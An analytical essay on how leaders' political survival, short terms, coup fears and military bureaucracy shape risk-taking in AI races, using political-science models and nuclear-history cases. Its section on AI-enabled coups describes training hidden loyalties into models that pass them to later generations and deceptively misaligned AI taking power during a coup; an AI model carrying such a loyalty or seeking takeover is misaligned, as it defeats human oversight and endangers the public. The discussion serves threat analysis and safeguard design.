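Suppose a leader has a 20 percent chance of staying in office. Rushing an AI system into use would give a 40 percent chance of a success that saves the leader and a 10 percent chance of a disaster. In the other 50 percent of cases, the system has no effect and the leader loses office anyway. A leader who cares only about office will rush, because that doubles the chance of keeping it. If success is worth +10 to the country, disaster −100 and everything else 0, the expected value of rushing for the country is 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −6.

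The country would want to rush only if the chance of disaster were below 4 percent. The leader would rush for any chance of keeping office above 20 percent, whatever happens otherwise. Most real people would not go that far, because they would mind a disaster for its own sake. If keeping office is worth 1, losing it 0 and a disaster −*D*, then rushing is worth 0.4 − 0.1*D* and waiting is worth 0.2, so the leader rushes if *D* is below 2. A leader who is certain to lose office by waiting rushes if *D* is below 4, and one with at least a 40 percent chance of keeping office by waiting never rushes.

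Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, use the phrase for continuing a losing war, not for starting one. In their model, citizens know much less than the leader about whether a war is a good idea, so they judge the leader by how it turns out. The threat of removal after a defeat discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a leader who is losing a reason to fight on, even when well-informed citizens would stop. Citizens also sometimes remove a leader who made the best possible decision in a hard case. Voters would probably find it at least as difficult to judge whether a government had taken sensible risks with an AI system as to judge a decision about war. A government that is behind in an AI race is in much the same position as a leader who is losing a war.

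Better-informed voters might not solve the problem, though. Goemans and Fey (2008) get the same behavior in *Risky but Rational*, using a model where everyone has complete information. The outcome of a dispute runs from 0 to 1, and each member of the group that keeps the leader in power supports the leader with a probability equal to the outcome. The leader needs support from more than half of them to stay in power. By their formula, a leader with 200 such members has an 8 percent chance of staying in power at an outcome of 0.4, 50 percent at 0.5 and 92 percent at 0.6.

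A leader heading for a guaranteed outcome of 0.4 would gain a lot from an even bet between 0.2 and 0.6. The average outcome would still be 0.4, but the leader's chance of staying in office would rise from 8 to 46 percent. For a leader heading for a guaranteed 0.6, an even bet between 0.4 and 0.8 would lower that chance from 92 to 54 percent. The same leader would therefore take risks when losing but avoid them when winning, without any change in temperament.

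Among gambles with an average outcome of 0.4, the losing leader's best one gives the country roughly a 65 percent chance of an outcome just above 0.6 and a 35 percent chance of 0, the worst possible outcome. It raises the leader's chance of staying in office to about 62 percent. A leader who loses office is no worse off if the defeat is total, so the best gamble for the leader puts all of its losses at 0.

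A rival could prevent this gamble by conceding an outcome of about 0.52 instead of 0.4, which would give the losing leader the same chance of survival. But the rival's leader has supporters too, and Goemans and Fey find that whether the two sides settle can depend on whose supporters care more about the outcome. If the rival's supporters care less, its leader can make the concession, but if they care more, the leader may do better to let the gamble go ahead.

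Goemans and Fey's historical case is Germany's decision, around the turn of 1917, to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. Germany's leaders knew this would probably bring the United States into the war. Britain understood the danger from the submarines and still didn't offer terms that might have ended the fighting. They mention a new weapon as one way for a leader to create risk deliberately, and an immature AI system could serve the same purpose. In their model, the underlying problem is that supporters can't commit in advance to keeping a leader who has failed.

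### What happens to leaders who fall

How tempting the gamble is also depends on what leaders can expect after they leave office. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) recorded what happened to leaders in the year after they left, using data on 2,130 leaders of 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. Of those who left in a regular way, such as through an election defeat or a term limit, 8 percent went into exile, went to prison or died. Of those who left irregularly, usually because they were removed by force, 80 percent did: 41 percent went into exile, 22 percent went to prison and 18 percent died.

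To apply these figures to the earlier example, suppose that keeping office is worth 1 to the leader, punishment is worth −1, and −*D* covers everything the leader suffers in a disaster. If a leader who loses office has an 8 percent chance of being punished, the leader rushes when *D* is below 2.24. If the chance is 80 percent, the threshold rises to 4.4. A leader who rated a disaster at −4 would therefore wait in the first case and rush in the second, even though the technology and the chance of staying in power are the same in both.

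Goemans also finds that losing an international crisis or a war makes an irregular exit more likely but has no clear effect on regular exits. An elected leader who expects at worst a quiet retirement therefore has much less reason to gamble than one who might go to prison. He concludes that the usual explanation, that leaders start conflicts to save themselves, applies only to those who fear an irregular exit.

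*Fighting for Survival*, an earlier article by Goemans (2000), suggests that leaders of mixed regimes, which fall between democracies and dictatorships, are more willing to gamble than leaders of either. Only in mixed regimes were leaders likely to lose power and suffer further punishment after a moderate defeat as well as after a disastrous one. Accepting moderately bad terms gained them nothing, so they preferred to fight on. Wars that mixed regimes were losing lasted longer than others and killed more soldiers on both sides.

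A dictatorship that became partly accountable could thus become more willing to gamble, until further reform made it less willing. The finding is mildly reassuring about the current AI race, since most political scientists would class the United States as a democracy and China as a dictatorship. But it concerns wars that were going badly, and a race that threatened to destroy a leader's standing at home might not follow the same pattern.

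### Insecure leaders start fewer crises

Chiozza and Goemans, in *Peace through Insecurity*, find that insecure leaders start fewer international crises, the opposite of what we would expect if leaders gamble when they are about to fall. Their data cover 1,505 leaders from 1919 to 1992, with one observation for each leader in each year. Truman and Eisenhower, for example, have separate observations for 1953, when both held office and only Eisenhower started a crisis with Guatemala.

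A leader's insecurity in office may lead to a crisis, and a crisis may also make a leader less secure, so Chiozza and Goemans estimate the two effects together. They find that a higher risk of losing office makes a leader less likely to start a crisis, and that a higher risk of a crisis makes a leader more likely to lose office. Their results suggest that democracies start fewer crises partly because democratic leaders are less secure.

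One explanation is that conflict is dangerous for any leader, and secure leaders are more likely to stay in office after a failure. Chiozza and Goemans cite earlier work on American presidents, who may use force more readily when high approval protects them, and on democracies, which tend to get into wars early in the electoral cycle.

They also point out that the gamble makes sense only if winning keeps the leader in office, which is far from guaranteed. In Goemans's later data, victory in war only weakly lowered the risk of a regular exit. Winston Churchill, George H. W. Bush and Turkey's Bülent Ecevit all won wars and then lost elections. If success in the AI race saved the leader only half the time, the 40 percent chance of success in the example would mean a 20 percent chance of staying in office, the same as waiting. Rushing would then only add the risk of disaster.

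The evidence is mixed. In the later data, leaders who started conflicts were less likely to lose office than leaders at peace, and the difference was larger for irregular exits. This could be because conflict protects leaders or because secure leaders start more conflicts. Chiozza and Goemans also treat all exits alike, which could hide gambling by the minority of leaders who fear prison or death. Still, their result is a good reason not to assume that a politically weak president or party leader will race harder. The case for gambling is stronger when a leader is already losing, expects severe punishment and would clearly be saved by a success.

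### Four years against twenty

A leader who doesn't fear prison and has no interest in a desperate bet may still take too much risk because their time in office is short. Suppose careless AI development carries a 2 percent risk of disaster each year. The chance of a disaster is then about 33 percent over 20 years (1 − 0.98²⁰), but just under 8 percent over a four-year term (1 − 0.98⁴).

Suppose a precaution would halve the yearly risk from 2 percent to 1 percent. Over 20 years, it would cut the total risk by 15 percentage points, from 33 to 18 percent. Over one four-year term, it would cut the risk by only about 4 points, from 7.8 to 3.9 percent. If the precaution also slows progress, and the slowdown seems as bad as 10 extra points of risk, then the precaution is worthwhile for a country that looks 20 years ahead but not for a leader who looks ahead only to the end of the term.

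A short horizon also makes it harder to wait for safer technology. In the earlier example from Stafford and colleagues, a leader at level 2 with two periods left has only a 44 percent chance of reaching level 3, where deployment is safe, while still in office. If someone else will get the credit for a safe deployment, the leader has more reason to deploy now, despite the risk.

A short horizon makes a leader more reckless mainly when the benefits of racing come early and the dangers come late. If most of the danger comes in the weeks after a launch, the leader who orders the launch will still be in office and has reason to take it into account. If winning the race takes eight years, a leader with four left won't get the credit and may not want to spend much on racing. A short horizon also matters less to leaders who care about their place in history or what happens to the country after they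 leave office.

By the same arithmetic, a secure ruler who expects another 20 years in power would face the full 33 percent and has more reason to be careful than a president with one term left. But the security that lengthens a ruler's horizon also protects the ruler from blame. This protection seems to matter more in the crisis data, where secure leaders started more crises. Crises end fairly quickly, though, so those data may be a poor guide to a danger that builds up over decades.

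### Leaders who are too careful

Accountability can also stop a leader from taking a risk that the country should take. A project might have a 40 percent chance of success and only a 1 percent chance of disaster. With the earlier values, the country expects 0.4 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = +3. Suppose the leader has an 80 percent chance of staying in office without the project. Success would raise that to 90 percent, an expensive failure would lower it to 60 percent, and a disaster would reduce it to zero. Going ahead would give the leader about a 71 percent chance of staying in office, so the leader turns down a project that would be good for the country.

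Downs and Rocke examine how citizens can discourage leaders from being too passive or too aggressive. This is hard because citizens mostly see results. If they punish every failure harshly, secure leaders will avoid good risks, while desperate leaders will still have a reason to take bad ones.

Too much caution in one country makes the world safer if that country is the laggard, because the frontrunner can then take more care. But it can make the world more dangerous if that country is the frontrunner. Suppose the frontrunner's voters would punish their leader for an accident at home but not for one caused by a rival, even though either would harm both countries. In the first race example, if that leader insisted on a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.75, the frontrunner would lose to a less careful laggard, and the risk of disaster would rise from 25 percent to slightly more than 50 percent.

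### Elections and AI risk in 2026

Roussel and colleagues attribute a short-term outlook to a party trying to keep the presidency, but that outlook doesn't necessarily favor racing. They also cite polling in which 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A party that thought only about the next election might see this as a reason to slow down.

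Research on wartime presidents also suggests that electoral pressure can either restrain or encourage escalation. *War on the Ballot*, Payne's study of the Korean, Vietnam and Iraq wars, describes three ways a president's wish for re-election can do this. A president who thinks escalation is necessary but is afraid of losing votes will delay it until after the election if possible. If it can't wait, the president chooses a smaller or quieter version, such as fewer troops or covert sabotage instead of bombing. A president who would rather hold back but thinks voters want toughness may escalate more than seems wise. The pressure is usually strongest just before an election, though Payne finds that it doesn't rise steadily over the four-year term.

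Applied to AI, this suggests that a president who favors fast development will delay or proceed quietly if voters are worried. American voters were worried before the midterm elections of November 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64 percent held that view. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026) describes another October poll, in which majorities held both views.

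On September 12, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development. Two days later, President Donald Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a hoax, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI and data centers. A week after the post, he was still dismissing the fears, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

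Basu (2026) argues in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump took this position because he had come to see the AI boom as his own, and the calls for safety as an attempt to deny him his place in history. If so, he had a private stake of the kind race models leave out. But Basu also writes that Trump had favored rapid AI development from the start, which makes it hard to attribute his September statements to the approaching election.

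Trump's stated reasons also fit the single-actor model quite well. A leader who cared only about the national interest would also race if he thought the danger was imaginary and believed that a slowdown would help China. In the model from Roussel and colleagues, evenly matched states race if they rate the harm from a disaster low enough, and someone who sincerely believed the risk was a hoax would rate it near zero. Trump's statements alone don't establish whether a private stake or a mistaken belief about the danger influenced him. The two need different remedies, because better evidence about the risk could change the belief but not the stake.

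Gambling for resurrection fits Trump poorly because he was not on the ballot in 2026 and the Constitution bars him from being elected president again. A short time horizon is more plausible because his term ends in January 2029, although a president concerned with his place in history would have some reason to worry about what happened after he left office.

The politicians who did have to face voters behaved more as Payne's account would suggest. ABC News' *Trump breaks with many Republican midterm candidates, voters on key tech issues* (2026) describes a split between the president and many of his party's candidates. *Trump's adamant AI stance* (Leubsdorf, 2026) reports that Texas Governor Greg Abbott, a strong Trump supporter in a tight race for re-election, reversed his position in a dispute over data centers and urged state environmental regulators to stop issuing new permits. The timing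 suggests an electoral motive but doesn't prove one.

This pressure may not have had much to do with the risk of an AI disaster. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) cites a poll in which nearly 55 percent of Trump's MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 percent wanted a pause. Yet only 29 percent of the same group would support a data center within 10 miles of their home. Among all voters, 63 percent opposed one nearby and 13 percent supported it. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's effects on the environment had also grown over the previous year.

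A politician could satisfy many of these voters by moving a data center somewhere else. Refusing permits might slow AI development by making computing power scarcer, but it wouldn't require anyone to test a system more carefully before using it. In race-model terms, such local opposition is more likely to reduce a country's capability than to raise its safety level. If the country is the frontrunner, a smaller lead could even force it to take less care.

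## Rulers who fear a coup

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) cites figures showing that coups accounted for more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. The title refers to the old problem that an army strong enough to defeat a foreign rival is also strong enough to remove the ruler it serves. Race models omit this problem. They assume that a country gains from being more capable, but a ruler who fears a coup also has to consider who at home will hold the new capability.

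### When a strong army stays loyal

McMahon and Slantchev doubt that the trade-off applies as widely as most scholars suppose. A general who seizes power also inherits the state's enemies, so a serious foreign threat makes a coup less attractive.

In their model, a ruler picks a general and gives the general resources. The army's strength, *S*, is those resources multiplied by the general's competence. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1 and the foreign enemy has a strength of *T*. In any fight, each side's chance of winning is its share of the two sides' combined strength. The general first decides whether to attempt a coup, and whoever is left in charge then has to face the enemy. Ruling is worth 1 to the general, loyal service is worth *b*, defeat is worth 0, and attempting a coup costs *c*. The general rebels if

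[*S*/(*S* + 1)] × [*S*/(*S* + *T*)] − *c* > *b* × [*S*/(*S* + *T*)].

The paper's charts use *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.3. An army of strength 4 has an 80 percent chance of overthrowing the ruler. If the enemy has a strength of 1, the army would also have an 80 percent chance of beating it. A coup is then worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.34 to the general and loyalty is worth only 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the general rebels. If the enemy has a strength of 4, the army has only an even chance of beating it. A coup is then worth 0.1 and loyalty 0.125, so the general stays loyal.

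The ruler can also keep the general loyal by keeping the army weak. In the charts' other case, the general is 16 times as competent as the ruler. Against the weaker enemy, the ruler would then like an army of strength 3, after allowing for its cost, but anything above about 2.2 would provoke a coup. Holding the army to that limit lowers its chance of beating the enemy from 75 to 69 percent. Against the stronger enemy, the ruler wants an army of strength 4 and can safely have it, because the limit rises to about 4.5. McMahon and Slantchev prove that when the ruler and the general both know how serious the threat is, the ruler can always prevent a coup, though sometimes by accepting a weaker army.

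When the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does, the ruler may have to choose between a weaker army that will stay loyal and a stronger one that might rebel. Suppose the ruler can't tell whether the enemy's strength is 1 or 4. An army of strength 2.2 will be loyal in either case, but it has only a 35 percent chance against the stronger enemy. An army of strength 4 will rebel if the enemy is weak. The ruler then has a 20 percent chance of defeating the coup and a 20 percent chance of beating the enemy without the general, so the chance of surviving both is 4 percent. By the model's formulas, the ruler should risk the larger army only if at least about 96 percent sure that the enemy is strong.

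An AI race seems likely to produce this kind of uncertainty, since each side has limited information about its rival's progress, and the people running military AI programs will usually understand that progress better than the ruler does. These officials may also exaggerate the threat if they expect the ruler to cut their resources once the threat looks small.

Winning the race can also endanger a ruler. If the strong enemy disappears, the general of an army of strength 4 no longer has a reason to stay loyal, because a coup is now worth 0.5 and loyalty 0.25. A ruler in that position might prefer a long race to a decisive victory, a possibility that no race model allows for.

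McMahon and Slantchev assume that whatever helps an army against a foreign enemy helps equally in a coup. They accept that there are exceptions, possibly including submarines and fighter jets. Military AI probably varies in the same way. A system that finds mines at sea wouldn't help a general much in a coup, but one that plans operations and breaks into computer networks would.

The historical evidence is consistent with their argument but does not prove it. They cite studies in which coups were less likely during wars and international crises, when a ruler and a general can hardly disagree about whether there is a threat. But an army at war also has fewer opportunities for a coup, and nobody has measured the disagreement directly.

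### Coup-proofing and its price

*Coup-proofing* (Quinlivan 1999) describes how the regimes of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria made coups harder. They relied on family, ethnic or religious loyalties, built parallel armies and set up internal security agencies. They also encouraged expertise in the regular army, so coup-proofing doesn't always mean promoting incompetent officers. But it redirects resources, and Quinlivan concludes that it reduces the state's military power.

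In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge (2015) traces battlefield performance to promotions, training, command arrangements and the handling of information. Rulers under threat of a coup tend to manage all four in ways that waste military strength. For example, they may make units communicate only through the center, which hinders plotters but also makes it harder to fight a battle.

Iraq shows how quickly this can change. Saddam Hussein's army was a standard example of a coup-proofed force that fought badly, yet it fought quite well in the later years of the Iran-Iraq War. In *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, Talmadge (2013) uses declassified documents to show that Saddam changed his policies on all four points after he changed his view of the threats he faced. This is close to what McMahon and Slantchev would predict. They disagree with the common view that frightened rulers prefer incompetent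 officers. In their model, a ruler always does better to appoint the ablest general and cut the budget, because the ruler has to pay for resources but not for competence. A ruler who applied this to AI would hire the best engineers and ration their computing power.

It is less clear that coup-proofing makes rulers safe. In Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*, the political scientist Erica De Bruin reports that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who have presidential guards or militarized police outside the army's command. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, finds that sophisticated measures give rulers more time but leave the risk of a coup high. A ruler who has tried everything else might therefore still want a better method, and could see obedient machines as one.

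### What this does to military AI

The simplest response to a dangerous technology is to keep it away from commanders. In the first race example, the lead was 0.3, the laggard's enmity was 0.4 and the frontrunner's safety level was 0.75. Suppose a ruler withholds the best systems from the armed forces and this lowers the country's capability by 0.1. If the country is the laggard, the lead grows to 0.4 and the frontrunner can take every precaution. If the country is the frontrunner, the lead shrinks to 0.2, the safety level falls to 0.5 and the risk of disaster doubles to 50 percent.

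A ruler may instead give the armed forces AI systems but insist on approving every important use. That could raise safety directly, because an operation that needs permission from the capital is slower to start and easier to stop. It could also leave the systems idle when an enemy cuts communications, so frontline officers will press for exceptions.

Fear of a coup can also speed up adoption. Soldiers can refuse orders or change sides, so a ruler who doubts them has a reason to replace them with machines, even ones that no one has tested properly. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime intact, and so have little motive to save the ruler from an uprising. Machines might seem more dependable to such a ruler because they have no careers to protect.

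Whether a ruler wants to slow down or speed up depends largely on who would control the winning system. In the earlier example, the laggard's payoffs were 100 for winning, 60 for losing and 0 for disaster. If the army would control the system, and its officers would have a 30 percent chance of using it to depose the laggard's ruler and leave them with nothing, winning is worth only 70 to the ruler. The ruler's personal enmity then falls from 0.4 to about 0.14, and the frontrunner can choose complete safety.

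Now suppose the system would obey only the ruler and make a coup impossible, while a ruler who lost the race would still face a 30 percent chance of being deposed. Losing is then worth 42, enmity rises to 0.58 and the frontrunner's safety level falls to about 0.52. The same fear of the army that made the ruler less competitive in the first case makes the ruler more competitive here. These figures are only illustrative, and they assume that the frontrunner knows what its rival's ruler fears.

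Safety also depends on what people tell the ruler. An engineer who reports a fault in a favored system may look disloyal, and an officer may keep quiet. If units cannot talk freely to one another, each may find the same fault without learning that others have found it too. The ruler could order a safety level of 0.75 and get 0.5 without knowing it.

### The French test of April 1961

Nuclear weapons are probably the nearest precedent for a technology that rulers want against foreign rivals but fear in the hands of their own officers. The most famous case is France's fourth nuclear test, conducted in the Algerian Sahara on April 25, 1961, during a revolt by four generals who opposed Algerian independence. The usual story, that Paris exploded the device to keep it from the rebels, goes back to a two-page account from 1968 that relied largely on one anonymous participant. Jeffrey Lewis writes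 in Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup* (2012) that people embellished the story with each telling.

Bruno Tertrais gives a more careful account in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013). Before the revolt, the French Atomic Energy Commission had postponed the test to May 1 because the device needed more work. On April 22, hours after the revolt began, President Charles de Gaulle brought the date forward. One of the rebels, General Maurice Challe, telephoned General Jean Thiry, who was in charge of the test. As the physicist Yves Rocard remembered the call, Challe asked Thiry not to explode his little bomb and said, "keep it for us, it will always be useful." Thiry gave vague answers and hesitated for about a day.

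Some troops at the site sympathized with the rebels. The guarded convoy meant to carry the device to the test tower set off empty, and an engineer drove the device there in his Citroën 2CV. The device exploded at 6:05 a.m. Nobody at the site knew that the four generals had given up about four hours earlier.

Tertrais concludes that de Gaulle mainly wanted to show that he was still in charge. If he had feared losing the device, he could have ordered staff at the site to destroy it at once. The rebels seem to have thought of the device late, and they couldn't have used it as a weapon without building a new way to assemble and detonate it. But Thiry chose the day partly out of fear of capture. The terrorism expert Brian Jenkins once dismissed the story as untrue, but RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) announces his book on the episode and says the generals "conceivably might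 have ended up with a nuclear device."

The test's outcome bears more directly on AI safety. Pierre Billaud, the engineer in charge, wrote that the device yielded 0.7 kilotons instead of the planned 15, and a classified report gives a similar range. He blamed heat and sand winds, which would normally have led to a postponement. Another historian says that the final preparations were incomplete when the order came. On either account, the operation was less careful because a leader needed to prove his authority at home, not because of the foreign race. A ruler who wanted to show command of a powerful AI system during a revolt could create the same pressure.

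In the same volume, Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan stress that the outcome depended on Thiry's personal choice. This was partly because the test base reported to Paris on operations but to the regional command on law and order, and the regional commander sided with the rebels.

### Chinese nuclear sites in the Cultural Revolution

China's nuclear program faced a longer and more violent crisis after Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966. Mark Stokes, also writing for Sokolski and Tertrais, writes that engineers at the main weapons factory, in Qinghai province, split into rival factions that September. In October the new missile force fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead across populated parts of China. The warhead exploded as planned, but some observers thought the test was unauthorized. Nie Rongzhen, who led the weapons program, later wrote that if the test had gone wrong,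 the consequences would have been "too ghastly to contemplate."

In January 1967, a radical group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy nuclear facilities, and Nie had the group intercepted. Wang Enmao, the military commander in Xinjiang, threatened to seize the Lop Nor test site unless Mao restrained the Red Guards, the movement's young radicals. Stokes dates the threat to February, while Tertrais places an indirect threat around December 1966. After soldiers killed 169 civilians while retaking a newspaper building in Qinghai, Premier Zhou Enlai approved martial law in the province and put the army in control of the weapons factory. China tested its first hydrogen bomb three months later.

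Haste may also have caused a Chinese nuclear test to fail in December 1967. Tertrais writes that observers blamed a hurried detonation. Domestic conflict seems to have made people less careful with nuclear devices in both France and China, though there is much less evidence for China.

The longer-term effect was the opposite. By 1969, officers had begun moving China's central warhead store to tunnels in the mountains of Shaanxi. A unit called 22 Base kept the warheads separate from the brigades that would launch them. It answered to the Central Military Commission, through which the Communist Party commands the armed forces. At the time of Stokes's study, brigades normally received warheads only when readiness was raised, or perhaps for training. Stokes thinks the turmoil helped produce this system, but he gives other possible reasons for the move, including fear of a Soviet attack and a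 1958 site survey. Pauly and Sagan likewise find it unclear whether security worries or nuclear doctrine kept the arsenal small.

The Party's tight custody of the warheads created its own safety risk, because separating them from the civilian industry that made them may have weakened the follow-up support that kept them reliable. In 1991, analysts in the missile force complained that few of the engineers responsible for reliability had hands-on experience inspecting warheads. Similarly, if a ruler restricted access to an AI system to a small, politically trusted unit, that unit might be slow to notice faults.

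The Party still worries about its officers. In October 2025, China's defense ministry announced that the Party had expelled nine senior officers, including He Weidong, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Wang Houbin, a commander of the missile force. In January 2026, it announced an investigation of the other vice chairman, Zhang Youxia. The ministry accused the nine of serious breaches of discipline and crimes involving very large sums of money, so the purge isn't clear evidence that Xi Jinping feared a coup. But it probably didn't make it easier for the remaining officers to report that an expensive AI program was failing.

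### Central and delegated control

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying difficulty the always/never problem. A state needs its nuclear weapons always to work when its leaders want them to and never to go off when they don't, as Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* explains. Under assertive control, leaders wait as long as they can before giving commanders the ability to use the weapons. Under delegative control, they give it earlier, as Eisenhower did in Europe. Assertive control favors "never", but an attack on the capital could then leave the whole force useless.

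Vipin Narang argues in the Institute for Security and Technology's *When and Why Cede Nuclear Authority* (2019) that the question is when a state hands over the ability to use its nuclear weapons, since every state does so at some point. Arceneaux argues in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* (2023) that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes unintended use more likely, even if neither side has crossed a red line.

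A ruler who fears a coup will tend to delegate late. This is the best reason to think that such fears could make military AI safer, but the argument has two limits. AI systems are useful partly because they act faster than a distant superior can, so waiting for central approval reduces their usefulness more than it does for a warhead that may never leave its tunnel. Central control also increases what a plotter gains by capturing the center. During the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, the plotters took President Mikhail Gorbachev's nuclear communications device. In Feaver's assessment for Sokolski and Tertrais, they had what they needed to give apparently valid orders to change alert levels, and perhaps even to launch. Pauly and Sagan point out that officers who opposed the coup could still countermand orders to particular units, which left human refusal as the last safeguard.

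### A coup without soldiers

Even dictators have always depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI systems could remove this dependence if they outperformed top human experts at tasks such as weapons design and cyberattacks. The paper estimates that if AI matched the human brain's efficiency, the largest company could run between 1 million and 10 billion human-equivalent copies by 2030.

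A head of state or military chief could carry out a coup by replacing people with AI systems that obey that leader alone. In one scenario, a government under foreign threat buys robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander in chief, insists that the robots obey him, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the leader without specifying which takes priority. The pressure of the race is enough to get the robots deployed with that question unresolved, even if no one is planning a coup at the time.

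The systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might have its AI researchers build one into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on to later generations until some of them ran military equipment. Or a few executives or officials might get exclusive use of the most capable systems and have them design weapons or take over someone else's military robots. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the other forces stayed out.

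A ruler who replaces unreliable generals with machines comes to depend on whoever trains the machines, and that person may be harder to watch. Generals who plot a coup have to recruit other officers, any of whom might reveal the plot. Once someone has trained a hidden loyalty into a model, they don't need to recruit more people, because each of the thousands of copies the government makes has the same loyalty.

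Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to add rules against helping with coups to the documents that define how their systems behave, to audit models for secret loyalties, and to build security that works even against their own senior executives. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and to ensure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Buying from several suppliers resembles the parallel armies that Quinlivan describes, but it would protect a constitution as well as a ruler.

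The people most able to abuse these systems are also well placed to remove the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of them, but argue that a leader can't remove all of them alone, and that some leaders will only think of seizing power if they see a clear chance. This seems persuasive for a country with working courts and a legislature, and they say their proposals are meant for democracies. An autocrat might like having several suppliers but would hardly accept a limit on what one person can command.

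Another reply is that the AI systems might not stay loyal to the plotter. In the LessWrong forum's discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, to take power. The plotter has to trust the systems to seize power and can't easily use other people to control them during the coup. Davidson and colleagues partly agree, writing that a coup using deceptively misaligned systems might succeed for a while, until the systems took over. If that is right, a leader planning a coup and a cautious leader should want many of the same tests of their AI systems, but the plotter can't ask outsiders to run them.

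### Officers and machines

Some precautions guard against both coups and AI malfunctions. If a system can't reach weapons or outside networks without approval from people who control the connection, neither a rebellious colonel nor a malfunctioning model can easily use that connection. Keeping warheads apart from missiles works the same way, and a ruler might impose a similar separation on AI purely out of suspicion of the army.

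Other precautions work only against officers. A password that only the ruler knows stops a general from giving orders to a system, but it doesn't help if the system acts without orders. Splitting the army into rival forces helps against human plotters, but if every force runs copies of the same model, a single flaw could affect them all. A ruler who removes every soldier capable of disobeying also removes the people who might refuse a machine's mistaken instructions.

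The danger of a coup and the danger from misaligned AI differ most when the race becomes tense. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who faces a grave and well-understood threat can safely give a general more power, because the general would have to face the same enemy after a coup. Saddam Hussein, for example, loosened his control of the army when the war with Iran went badly. A foreign enemy gives a misaligned AI system no such reason for loyalty, so a ruler who also loosened control over AI systems could be making a serious mistake.

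## Military services: missions, budgets and prestige programs

Even officers who would never consider a coup have their own stakes in military AI. An air force may want a new aircraft because the country needs it, but also because it gives pilots something to fly or keeps a mission away from the navy. Most officers probably believe that what is good for their service is good for the country. Their choices about what to buy, test and use still help determine the country's capability and safety level, which race models attribute to a single player.

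### Three explanations of one crisis

Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) explains the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in three ways. In the first, the rational actor model, a government compares its options and picks the one that best serves its goals. On this reading, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba because the Soviet Union was behind in long-range missiles. President Kennedy likewise chose a blockade because it put pressure on Khrushchev without necessarily leading to war.

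In the organizational model, a government's actions come from large organizations following their routines. This explains why Soviet troops in Cuba camouflaged their missile sites only after American spy planes had found them. The units building the sites used their standard procedures, which nobody had adapted to Cuba. Routines also limited Kennedy, who wanted a "surgical" air strike. The Air Force's existing plan called for much heavier bombing, and the Air Force couldn't promise to destroy every missile. The Navy already had ships in the area and a plan for a blockade.

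In the governmental politics model, policy results from bargaining among officials with different interests and unequal influence. Most of Kennedy's advisers favored an air strike at first, while his brother Robert and others close to him preferred a blockade. Kennedy rejected a purely diplomatic response, partly because he didn't want to look weak to the hawks among his advisers.

A country might deploy a badly tested AI system because its testers used a routine that works for missiles but misses the ways a learning system fails, or because the navy accepted the army's system in return for support for its own. A race modeler would instead infer that the country's leaders thought the risk was worth taking. Allison warned that an imaginative analyst can find a rational purpose behind anything a government does, so the modeler's explanation will nearly always seem to fit. Critics reply that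 Allison's alternatives to the unitary-actor model exaggerate how much presidents have to bargain with their subordinates.

### What a service defends

In March 1948 James Forrestal, the first US secretary of defense, asked the service chiefs, "Who will do what with what?" The Air Force and Navy were fighting over nuclear bombers, and the Army and Marine Corps over their size. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence Meets Bureaucratic Politics* (2019) uses these disputes to argue that AI will cause similar ones.

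Morton Halperin, a political scientist who had worked in the Pentagon, explained such disputes in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974). He argued that the dominant group in any organization has a view of the organization's "essence", meaning the missions it exists to perform and the kind of people who should perform them. For the Air Force of the 1950s, this was flying bombers against the Soviet Union. A service fights for whatever supports its essence and neglects tasks that don't, such as carrying another service's troops. It also values autonomy and often prefers a smaller budget it controls to a larger one it doesn't.

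Halperin's argument can help predict when a service will want more AI than the country should have, and when it will want less. The table gives two invented examples.

| | AI system that replaces the service's pilots | AI system that expands the service's main mission |
|---|---|---|
| Military benefit | 10 | 10 |
| Cost | −4 | −4 |
| Expected harm from accidents | −4 | −8 |
| **Net value to the country** | **+2** | **−2** |
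| Effect on the service's standing | −5 | +3 |
| Accident harm that the service bears | −4 | −4 |
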